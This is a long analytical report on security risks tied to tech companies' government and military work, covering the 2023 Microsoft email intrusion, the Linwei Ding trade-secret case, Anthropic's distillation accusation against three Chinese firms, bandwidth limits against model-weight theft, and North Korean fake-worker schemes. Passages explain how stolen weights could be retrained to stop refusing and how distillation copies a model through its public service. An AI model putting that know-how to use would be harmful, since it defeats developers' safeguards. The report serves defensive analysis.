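The 2023 intrusion is the clearest evidence that depending on one supplier is dangerous. Twenty-two organisations with separate staff and security teams had email stolen with the same key. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, so they also depended on it to find out what had happened. Attackers can also turn a supplier's tools against its customers, as they did in the attack on Stryker.

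The reply is that a large supplier can afford better defences than most agencies could build. Both sides can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20 agencies run their own email and each has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, two agencies a year suffer one. If they all move to a single supplier with a 2% chance of a breach that exposes every customer, the average falls to 0.4 agencies a year (0.02 × 20). But the government now has a 2% chance each year of having all 20 agencies' email exposed at once, which would almost never happen if the agencies ran their own systems and their breaches were independent.

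The SharePoint attacks show that such breaches may not be independent. The affected agencies ran their own servers, but they all used Microsoft's software, so the same flaws exposed them in the same month. An agency that leaves the cloud still depends on its supplier if it keeps using the supplier's software.

The attacks also provide some evidence that cloud services can be safer than customers' own servers. The Energy Department said that its wide use of Microsoft's cloud services had limited the damage, according to Xcitium's *US Nuclear Security Agency Breached via Microsoft SharePoint Zero-Day*. The department had reason to play down the breach, but its explanation is consistent with the flaws, which affected only customers' own servers. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) similarly reports that Ukraine's government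 moved data to foreign clouds after the invasion because its own infrastructure was under constant physical and electronic attack.

But a large supplier does not always defend its customers better. In 2023 a government security team noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The team needed Microsoft's log, but its success suggests that agencies should keep their own skilled staff even after they move to the cloud.

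Some of the danger comes from the cloud's design rather than the supplier's size. If each customer has a separate signing key, as the board recommended, a thief who steals one key gets only that customer's data. Agencies could then use a large supplier without all depending on the same key. They could also divide their work among several suppliers, but Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market. Congress has asked how often the Pentagon buys cloud services without competition, and the DoD Office of Inspector General began its *Audit of the DoD's Sole Source Awards for Cloud Computing* (2026) in January.

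### What the spies were after

Storm-0558's choice of mailboxes is strong evidence that it wanted the government's messages about China and broke into Microsoft to reach them. State Department investigators soon found that the mailboxes' owners were helping to prepare Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing in June 2023. Raimondo and Burns also dealt with China. Even when the hackers were inside Microsoft's own network in 2021, they looked for documents about its identity systems.

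Most of this information was diplomatic and commercial, and the board does not name any Pentagon mailbox among the victims. Bacon sits on the House Armed Services Committee, but he also belongs to the House Taiwan Caucus, so China may have been interested in him for non-military reasons. If Microsoft had never worked for the Pentagon, the State Department could still have kept its mail in Exchange Online, and the group would have had much the same reason to steal the key. Microsoft's government work was therefore very probably the reason for the intrusion, but its military work probably was not.

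Military work created the exposure in the escort programme, which Microsoft designed to satisfy the Pentagon's citizenship rule. No attack through the programme is known, so there is no attacker's motive to explain.

It is unclear whether the SharePoint attackers were looking for military secrets. Linen Typhoon has stolen information from government and defence organisations since 2012, so it may have wanted such secrets from some of the victims. Storm-2603's use of ransomware looks more like an attempt to make money, though Microsoft was not sure of the group's aims. The victims included a tax department and a state legislature, which were unlikely to hold military secrets, and the hackers may simply have entered whatever vulnerable servers they could find. Another victim, a nuclear weapons agency, would be a valuable target for almost any spy, but nobody has shown that the hackers singled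 it out.

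## Theft of AI models and chip designs

AI developers' model weights, training methods and chip designs are all worth stealing. In 2026 an American court sentenced Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing chip and software designs. An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Also in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude through its public service.

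### What a rival army would gain

Stolen weights would be useful soonest, because the thief can run the finished model without the developer seeing the questions or closing the account. An army could train the model further to stop it refusing certain requests. If its enemy used the same model, the army could also test it for weaknesses as often as it liked without anyone noticing. The army would still need enough chips to run the model, and its copy would fall behind as the developer released better versions.

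Stolen chip designs and training methods take longer to put to use than a stolen model. A chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip and software that makes thousands of chips work together. But designs and methods stay useful longer than any single model because they help train the next one. They would be most valuable to a country that cannot buy the best foreign chips and has to get more out of its own.

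Copying a model by questioning it through its public interface is the cheapest method, but it produces the least complete copy. The copy acquires only the abilities that the questions bring out. Its weights also differ from the original's, so a weakness that an army finds in the copy may not exist in the original.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computing for AI, run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded them to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

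Many of the documents described Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself. The indictment lists the specifications of two generations of TPU, details of how Google sets up its GPUs, and the design of the software that assigns work to both. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* also lists a custom network card that carries data quickly between the machines in an AI supercomputer. Ding had taken much of what an engineer would want to know to build the machine that trains a model, but none of the trade secrets listed was a set of model weights.

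The designs had commercial value. Google intended some of the chips to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

In 2024, prosecutors alleged that he took more than 500 files. A revised indictment the next year raised the figure to more than 1,000, and at trial prosecutors spoke of more than 2,000 pages.

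Ding was also looking for work in China. On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China meeting investors. By May 2023 he had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for running AI supercomputers. In one document, the company cited its experience with Google's system and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Ding did not tell Google about either company.

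### How he avoided notice and how Google caught him

Google's network automatically monitored and logged certain data transfers. Ding evaded this by copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. A Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting had removed identifying information, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A monitoring system that identifies confidential files by their label or origin may miss a new document containing the same text.

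Google also compared when employees scanned their badges at its doors with where they logged in. While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, a colleague scanned his badge in California. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the colleague as an intern. The scans made Ding appear to be at work, but a login from China on the same day should have set off an alert.

Google noticed only when he started uploading files again on 2 December 2023, this time to a second account. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy of Google's information, but did not mention the hundreds of files in his other account. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks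 before he resigned on 26 December.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also checked the security footage and saw the colleague with Ding's badge. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding's flight.

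Google detected Ding's December uploads, but evidence of the main theft had been in its records for up to 19 months. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft. Google seems to have searched the records properly only after it heard about a sales pitch. If it had searched them properly on 8 December, when Ding admitted to uploading files, it could have found the main theft three weeks earlier.

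### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of charges concerned the same documents. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft of trade secrets.

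Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. One also told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The claim that he had not used the documents was a better defense against the espionage charges than against the theft charges, because copying trade secrets for someone else's commercial benefit can be a crime even if the thief's business fails.

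To connect Ding with the Chinese government, prosecutors relied partly on his application to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. He had written that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level." They also presented evidence that he intended to help two state-controlled organisations develop a supercomputer and AI chips.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. The law required the intent to exist when Ding took the documents, but his talent plan application dated from late 2023 and the charged thefts had ended that spring. Chhabria found no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The judge found that by late 2023 Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer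 Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The theft convictions remained. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, but the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and thought that a sentence without prison would neither reflect its seriousness nor deter others. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports that Ding was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500.

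The restitution is only slightly more than a year of the salary Rongshu had offered, so the money alone would not deter an engineer who expected to get rich. Ding's lawyers argued that losing his career and possibly being removed from the United States were deterrents enough, but those losses matter less to someone who already plans to leave. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

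### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer writes a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematical problems, sends them to a strong model and saves the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model on the prompts and answers, adjusting its weights until its answers resemble the saved ones. If the saved answers include reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn those as well.

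Distillation is cheap because the owner of the strong model has already paid to find out how to produce good answers. AI companies regularly use it on their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The developer of the weaker model does not need the stronger model's weights.

### Anthropic's accusation

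On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission on an "industrial scale." It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release. It attributes 3.4 million to Moonshot, mainly about using software tools and interpreting images. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for a little over 150,000, about 1% of the total, with questions about reasoning and ways around censorship.

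Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies reportedly bought access through resellers, who ran large groups of accounts and mixed the distillation prompts with ordinary customers' requests. This was hard to spot, probably because the 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A programmer who uses Claude every day could reach that number within weeks. Some accounts may have been much busier, but a limit on each account low enough to stop the copying would also have annoyed paying customers.

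### The objections

Anthropic's attribution rests on its own records. VPN Central mentions matching internet addresses, payment patterns and metadata that pointed to particular researchers. This kind of evidence can be strong, especially if several accounts paid from the same source and sent nearly identical prompts, but only Anthropic can see all of it. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and benefits if customers and officials believe that its rivals' progress depends on copying. In the Ding case, by contrast, a jury and a judge heard both the evidence and the defence's answer to it, and half of the convictions were set aside.

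Even if the attribution is right, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the companies gained. A small set of carefully chosen answers could improve a model more than millions of repetitive ones. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Responding to the sanctions over Ding's company, China's commerce ministry said that China's AI achievements came from long-term basic research and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. That claim is too broad to accept on the ministry's word alone, but 150,000 exchanges would not explain DeepSeek's success either.

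Another objection is that all AI developers distil models. Fortune (2026) presented the dispute partly as a question of where "industry standard practice begins." Anthropic answers that the companies broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. The dispute is therefore about permission, since the technique is the same whether a company distils its own model or a competitor's. Critics can reply that AI developers trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking each author. This weakens the moral complaint, but it does not give a customer the right to open thousands of accounts under false pretences.

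Fortune also overstated the allegation by describing it as a violation of "corporate law". A breach of terms of service is usually a matter between a company and its customer, whereas Ding took internal documents that Google had never offered to anyone.

### The American response in 2026

The White House has accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. This could help the companies identify who is responsible, since each company sees only the accounts on its own service, while an intelligence agency may know who is behind a reseller. Outsiders would benefit only if the government published some of what it knew.

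The government has also begun to use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions on foreigners who steal American trade secrets or profit from the theft. The State Department first applied it on 24 February, the day after Anthropic's announcement, in an unrelated case. It sanctioned the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the UAE, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

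On 19 October the department sanctioned Zhisuan under the law, along with four companies connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that supports start-ups. Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct, so the sanctions matter mainly to MiraclePlus, which has backed several of China's most promising technology companies. The sanctions may include freezing MiraclePlus's American assets.

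According to the State Department, MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake in the company. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The 2024 indictment describes an agreement, signed in November 2023, that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. The indictment and the denial could both be true if Ding signed the agreement but the money never arrived, though neither side has said this. Beijing promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response to the sanctions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

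Sanctions on investors may discourage them from backing founders who advertise a former employer's secrets. Sanctions are less suited to distillation, because the answers Claude gives a customer are not obviously trade secrets.

### Transfer times and limits on outgoing data

The size of a model's weights gives defenders an advantage because large files take longer to steal. If a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each is stored in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

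A developer can make theft of a model's weights much harder by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. If the limit lengthens the copying from two hours to nine days, a thief can no longer finish in one evening after the staff go home and has to stay undetected for the whole nine days.

The limit has to leave room for customers, but text uses little bandwidth. A data centre that answers 10,000 people at once and sends each of them 200 bytes a second, which is faster than most people read, needs 16 megabits per second. With a limit of 20 megabits per second, a thief would need at least four and a half days to copy the terabyte, and using the whole connection would cut off the customers and attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection would need 46 days. Images and video are far larger than text, so a service that produces them could not set such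 a low limit.

A patient thief could stay under any limit on transfer speed by sending a little data each day for months. The developer should therefore also monitor how much data leaves in total and where it goes. Thieves can also shorten the transfer by storing each parameter in half a byte, which halves the file size but makes the model somewhat worse. A network limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, or protect weights that the developer itself sends to another data centre.

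Such limits would not have stopped Ding. If each of his 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, the collection would have totaled 200 megabytes, which he could have uploaded in under three minutes even at 10 megabits per second. Design documents are small enough to blend into an office's ordinary network traffic, so a company has to protect them by restricting who can open them and monitoring what those people do.

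Distillation gets round the limits differently. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude took up 5 kilobytes, they would total 80 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the model in the example. More importantly, Claude's answers are the product, so Anthropic wants them to leave the data centre and can only try to identify who is collecting them.

### What military contracts add

Nothing in the Ding case suggests that Google's military work was the reason for the theft. Ding began copying documents in May 2022, about seven months before the Pentagon chose Google as one of its four main cloud suppliers. The documents concerned machines that Google uses for its own products and rents to other companies. The indictment describes Google's business, from Search to YouTube, without mentioning the armed forces. Chhabria found that Ding wanted to make money, and an engineer with the same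 access and ambitions would have had the same reason to steal from a company that refused all military work.

The same is true of distillation, if Anthropic's account is right. The three companies sell AI models, and their customers pay for reasoning, tool use and image recognition. Claude was worth copying because it was good at these things. The Pentagon's use of Claude may have been a sign of quality, but programmers could judge that for themselves. The Chinese armed forces might later benefit from a model that learned from Claude, but that would not be evidence that the copying had a military purpose.

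Military contracts probably matter more for the theft of model weights than for the theft of chip designs. An intelligence service that wants to know how an enemy's system will behave needs the exact version, because it is looking for that version's mistakes, while a business that wants a good model can settle for an approximate copy. A contract to use a model in military planning therefore gives the service a reason to steal the weights even if its own country has equally good models. That reason weakens when the armed forces change supplier, as the Pentagon did after it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the armed forces use a specially trained version, the thief would need that version, not the one sold to the public.

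Military contracts also create more copies of a developer's models, because the developer has to install them on military networks. Those networks are harder to break into than an ordinary office network, but the developer no longer controls every place where its weights are stored. The Pentagon may also brief its AI suppliers on military matters, so foreign spies who approach the suppliers' engineers could seek that information as well as designs.

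Military work may strengthen a company's defences against theft. The White House promised to share intelligence with three developers that had all worked for the Pentagon, but it might have offered the same to any leading AI company because it regards the technology itself as a matter of national security.

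## False recruiters and false employees

Ding used access that came with his job at Google. Hackers without such access can trick an employee into handing it over, often by offering a better job, or they can get hired themselves under someone else's name. Iranian and North Korean hackers have made false job offers to people in aerospace and defence. North Korea also places its IT workers with foreign companies of many kinds, where they earn salaries and sometimes steal from their employers.

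### Google's study of defence suppliers

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, examines attacks on defence suppliers in *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026). The study covers two years of spying, sabotage and extortion, according to El Español's *La industria de defensa, bajo asedio digital* (2026). Its findings come from Google's internal data, as CybersecAsia's *Defense industrial bases face evolving cyber threats in 2026* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot check most of them.

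Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats* presents the findings alongside the company's security products and names the War Department, the German armed forces and a NATO agency as cloud customers. But American prosecutors have separately documented much of what Google reports about North Korean workers.

The study has four main themes, according to The Hacker News (2026). Russian hackers target companies whose technology is used in Ukraine, especially drone makers. North Korean and Iranian hackers approach employees and exploit hiring. Chinese groups break in through equipment at the edge of a company's network, such as routers and VPN appliances. Attacks on manufacturers in general threaten the supply of military parts. Over the two years, Chinese groups carried out more intrusions against defence and aerospace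 organisations than groups from any other country, according to *Battlefield innovation drives surge in cyber attacks on defence contractors* (Page, 2026).

Google found that hackers from all four countries targeted individuals. APT5, a Chinese group, sent tailored emails to current and former employees of large aerospace and defence contractors. Some emails included details about the employee's children, home area or local elections, according to The News International's *Google warns of state-sponsored cyberattacks targeting defense sector employees*. An Iranian group, UNC6446, hid malware in programs for writing a CV or taking a personality test. The Russian group UNC5125 sent prospective drone operators a questionnaire to gather information about them.

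A company's security software monitors the company's own computers and network, but usually not an engineer's private email or home laptop. Luke McNamara, the Google group's deputy chief analyst, said in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* (2026) that an engineer's LinkedIn account is as much a part of the attack surface as the corporate firewall. This gap in monitoring also limits Google's evidence, because if most approaches happen where no security team is looking, nobody knows how many there are or how often they work.

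### How a false job offer works

Operation Dream Job is a North Korean campaign against the aerospace, defence and energy industries. Google attributes it to UNC2970, a group that others call Lazarus.

The hackers first used Gemini, Google's AI model, to research large defence and cybersecurity companies and to map technical jobs and salaries, according to another article by The Hacker News (2026). An offer with the right job title and a plausible salary is easier to believe. Google can't easily block such searches because a real recruiter would make them too. According to Google, quoted in The Record, the searches blur the line between "routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance."

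The hackers then contact the engineer, posing as a recruiter from a real company. Once the engineer is interested, they give him or her a reason to open a file or enter a password. Google has described how Vietnamese hackers do this in a similar campaign. They send a skills test or an application form, often in a password-protected ZIP file, which many email scanners cannot open. They send other victims a link, supposedly for scheduling an interview, to a page that carries a large company's branding and steals their login details.

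If the engineer opens the file on a work laptop, the hackers may be inside the company's network at once. If the engineer uses a home computer, they can look for saved passwords and try to log in to the company as the engineer, and such a login looks much like ordinary work. The engineer also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the approach means telling the employer about the job search.

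UNC1549, an Iranian group, uses similar methods against aerospace and defence companies in the Middle East. Google found that the group's servers held false job descriptions, recruitment portals and surveys made to look like those of aerospace, drone and thermal imaging companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns*.

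AI is making these methods easier to use. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reported in November that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI platforms to impersonate recruiters, analyse stolen information and spread through networks. This may affect small suppliers most, since hackers who can prepare an approach in minutes have less reason to focus on the largest contractors. McNamara says hackers already target start-ups as well as large companies.

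### North Korean workers on the payroll

North Korean workers pose as applicants rather than recruiters. A worker uses an American's stolen identity to apply for a remote job and passes an online interview. The company sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in and attaches a device that lets the worker abroad see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse over the internet. Checking the laptop's location does not expose the fraud, because the laptop is in an American home. Investigators call a home with many such laptops a "laptop farm".

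In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states and charges over several of these schemes. The largest indictment, in Massachusetts, described a group that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024. The scheme brought in over $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, computer repairs and other losses. In a separate Georgia case, workers at two virtual currency companies allegedly stole more than $900,000 from their employers.

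One victim in the Massachusetts case was a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas used the company's laptop to open technical files without permission. Some of the stolen data was marked as falling under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology. Prosecutors did not name the company or describe the equipment. They call the intruder an "overseas co-conspirator", so it is unclear whether this was the person doing the job or somebody else using the same connection.

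Two of the American helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, pleaded guilty and were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Both admitted conspiring to commit fraud and launder money, and Kejia Wang also admitted conspiring to commit identity theft. The other eight defendants were still at large, so no trial has established what happened to the ITAR files or why someone took them.

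Another helper in the scheme was an active-duty member of the American armed forces with a Secret clearance, according to a charging document cited by CIO Dive. In July 2026 an FBI official disclosed that a North Korean had done remote contract work inside an unnamed federal agency, according to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*.

Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon* reports that attempts were growing by 27% a quarter, whereas The Independent describes a rise of nearly a third over a year. The difference is large, because 27% growth every quarter would multiply attempts by 2.6 in a year. Amazon's count covers only the applicants it caught, so some of the increase could come from better screening.

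### Which controls work

Checking identity documents stops a worker who has only a stolen name and number, but not one with a willing American partner. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland let North Koreans do jobs in his name. In March 2023 he showed his own passport and driving licence in an online interview with a Virginia company. The company hired him and assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration contract involving software for managing sensitive national defence information, according to the Justice Department. Vong collected more than $970,000 in salary from 13 companies and later received 15 months in prison, according to The Record's *Maryland man sentenced for N. Korea IT worker scheme*.

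Vong's CV falsely claimed a degree and 16 years of experience as a software developer. The company could have caught him by checking these claims with the university or a former employer, using contact details it had found itself. It could also have compared the face in the interview with the face in later video meetings.

Sending laptops only to verified addresses helps if the address must match the applicant's identity documents. It doesn't help if the company only confirms that the address exists, because laptop farms are in real homes. In October 2024 investigators recovered more than 70 laptops and remote access devices from eight locations, an average of about nine each. A courier might notice that many deliveries, but an employer that sent one laptop would not. Requiring new staff to collect the laptop in person and show identification is safer, though Vong could have passed that check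 too.

Letting staff work on their own computers removes this control. Google has warned that these computers often lack company monitoring, according to Claims Journal (2025).

In-person checks may cost more than the fraud they prevent. In the Massachusetts case, losses averaged roughly $30,000 per company, not counting wages. Suppose a company hires 1,000 remote workers a year, one of them is a false employee, and each in-person check costs $500 in travel and staff time. The company would spend $500,000 to avoid a loss of about $30,000. But for a maker of military equipment, one stolen design could cost far more than that. Such a company could save money by requiring in-person checks only for jobs with access to sensitive files.

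Limiting access is the best protection once checks have failed to detect an impostor. If new workers can open only the files their tasks require, a false employee can steal little, and so can a false recruiter who obtains a new worker's password. These limits slow work because people have to request access and wait for approval. The delay is greatest for staff who maintain computer systems, since they may need broad access to find a fault.

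Screening applicants does not protect existing employees from false recruiters. McNamara recommends strict login checks and keeping identities separate, so that an intruder has to do something suspicious to get further. Companies could also, at little cost, let staff report strange job offers without penalty.

### When suspicion falls on nationality

The Georgia indictment describes workers who used the names Bryan Cho and Peter Xiao, but false workers usually claim to be Americans, and the Massachusetts group used real Americans' identities. Christina Chapman of Arizona, who helped such workers, got 102 months in prison for a $17 million scheme involving more than 300 companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Employers who hear of cases like the one in Georgia may begin to distrust honest applicants with Korean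 or Chinese names, or employees who have family in those countries, but that distrust would not have exposed Chapman or the service member with a clearance.

Even a fairly accurate screening system will flag many honest people. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are false, and the system flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It would flag 18 false applicants and about 100 honest ones. If the system treats a foreign name or university as suspicious, most of those 100 people will come from the same few groups. A flag should therefore lead to a further check and a chance to explain, not automatic rejection.

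Companies have disclosed little about how they handle this risk. Amazon says that its AI model looks for links to nearly 200 "high-risk institutions" and for inconsistencies in applications and locations, and that people then check the results. Human review is a useful safeguard, but if the list includes universities, the screening could count against their honest graduates. The number of applicants Amazon blocked does not show how many were honest. Without figures for mistaken rejections by nationality, outsiders cannot tell whether the screening is fair.

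Export rules add to the difficulty because a company handling ITAR files must check whether its staff may legally see them. The rules generally allow access to permanent residents as well as citizens, so they do not justify treating an American born in China differently from one born in Ohio.

### Secrets or wages

Military work very probably prompted the false job offers that Google describes. APT5 wrote to defence contractors' staff, and UNC1549 imitated makers of drones and thermal cameras, presumably to attract people who know those products. McNamara says campaigns against defence suppliers often aim to steal designs and research, or to gain access for use in a future war.

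A study of defence suppliers cannot show how often the same hackers approach other companies. UNC2970 also targets energy companies, and the North Korean group APT45 has attacked South Korean carmakers. Google's published findings also do not show that hackers approach engineers at cloud or AI companies because of those companies' Pentagon contracts.

Most North Korean workers seem to want wages, so these companies would face false applicants even if they did no military work. Schmidt described the workers' aim as "get hired, get paid", with the money going to North Korea's weapons programmes. The range of employers supports his account. The scheme has spread to Europe, Asia and industries outside technology, according to Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations*, and The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports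 applications for jobs that would reveal few military secrets.

The theft from the Californian contractor involved both kinds of gain, and perhaps both motives. The company was one of more than 100 that hired workers through the scheme, so the job was probably a source of wages. The contractor had ITAR files to steal because of its military work. The thief might have wanted them for North Korea's armed forces, but may also have hoped to sell them or demand a ransom. The FBI has warned that North Korean workers hold stolen code for ransom, according to Security Magazine.

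Some workers may deliberately seek defence jobs. Claims Journal describes one who used at least 12 false identities and applied to several defence and government organisations in late 2024. Such employers tend to check applicants more thoroughly, so someone who wanted only a salary could have found easier targets. According to the Justice Department, at least one company that employs these workers is subordinate to North Korea's defence ministry, so any designs its workers steal could easily reach the armed forces. This makes espionage plausible in that worker's case, but only a full list of the worker's applications would show whether defence was the target or just one industry among many.

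## Staff protest over military contracts at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Genuine employees can also disrupt a company's military work, by refusing to do it or by telling the public about it. Their leverage over their employers has varied a great deal. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract, and the company let it lapse. In 2026 about a thousand objected to a broader one, and Google went ahead. Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, and OpenAI added limits to its Pentagon agreement within days of reaching it in 2026. The protesters gave the military work as their reason, so there is little doubt that it helped cause the protests.

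### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a pilot programme to develop software that could recognise objects in drone footage and help find targets. Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that in 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Several employees resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. The company also published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms.

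The employees had leverage because Maven required engineers to build software for a particular military task, and a refusal by those engineers would have directly delayed the project. An 18-month pilot was also easier for Google to give up than a service the armed forces already relied on.

The Maven protest's success was unusual even in 2018, when similar pressure failed at Microsoft. Some employees asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud project and the forerunner of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered that the company should support the people who defend the country, and that taking part would give it a voice in how the armed forces use new technology. Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019.

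### Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and supply cloud services to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies from shutting down services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. Even if employees showed that it was, the contract would leave Google little room to withdraw.

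Google employees in the United States held sit-ins over the Nimbus contract in 2024, and the company fired some of the protesters. The firings probably discouraged others, but they also publicised the contract. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, first heard of Nimbus because of the firings. Her office had no organised opposition then, but in February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside it.

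After Maven, Google made a pledge on weapons and surveillance that gave employees a written standard to hold managers to. In February 2025 the company removed the pledge from its public website. Employees could still argue that military work was wrong, but not that it broke Google's published rules.

### The letters of 2026

The new round of protest began in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder. They asked Google to rule out surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to refuse the same uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*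 reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of the rival companies had also signed a court filing supporting Anthropic.

On 27 April hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, warning that AI systems make mistakes and can "centralize power", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported more than 580 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents. The employees' main practical argument was that Google could not see how anyone used its models on classified networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to rely on what the Pentagon told it.

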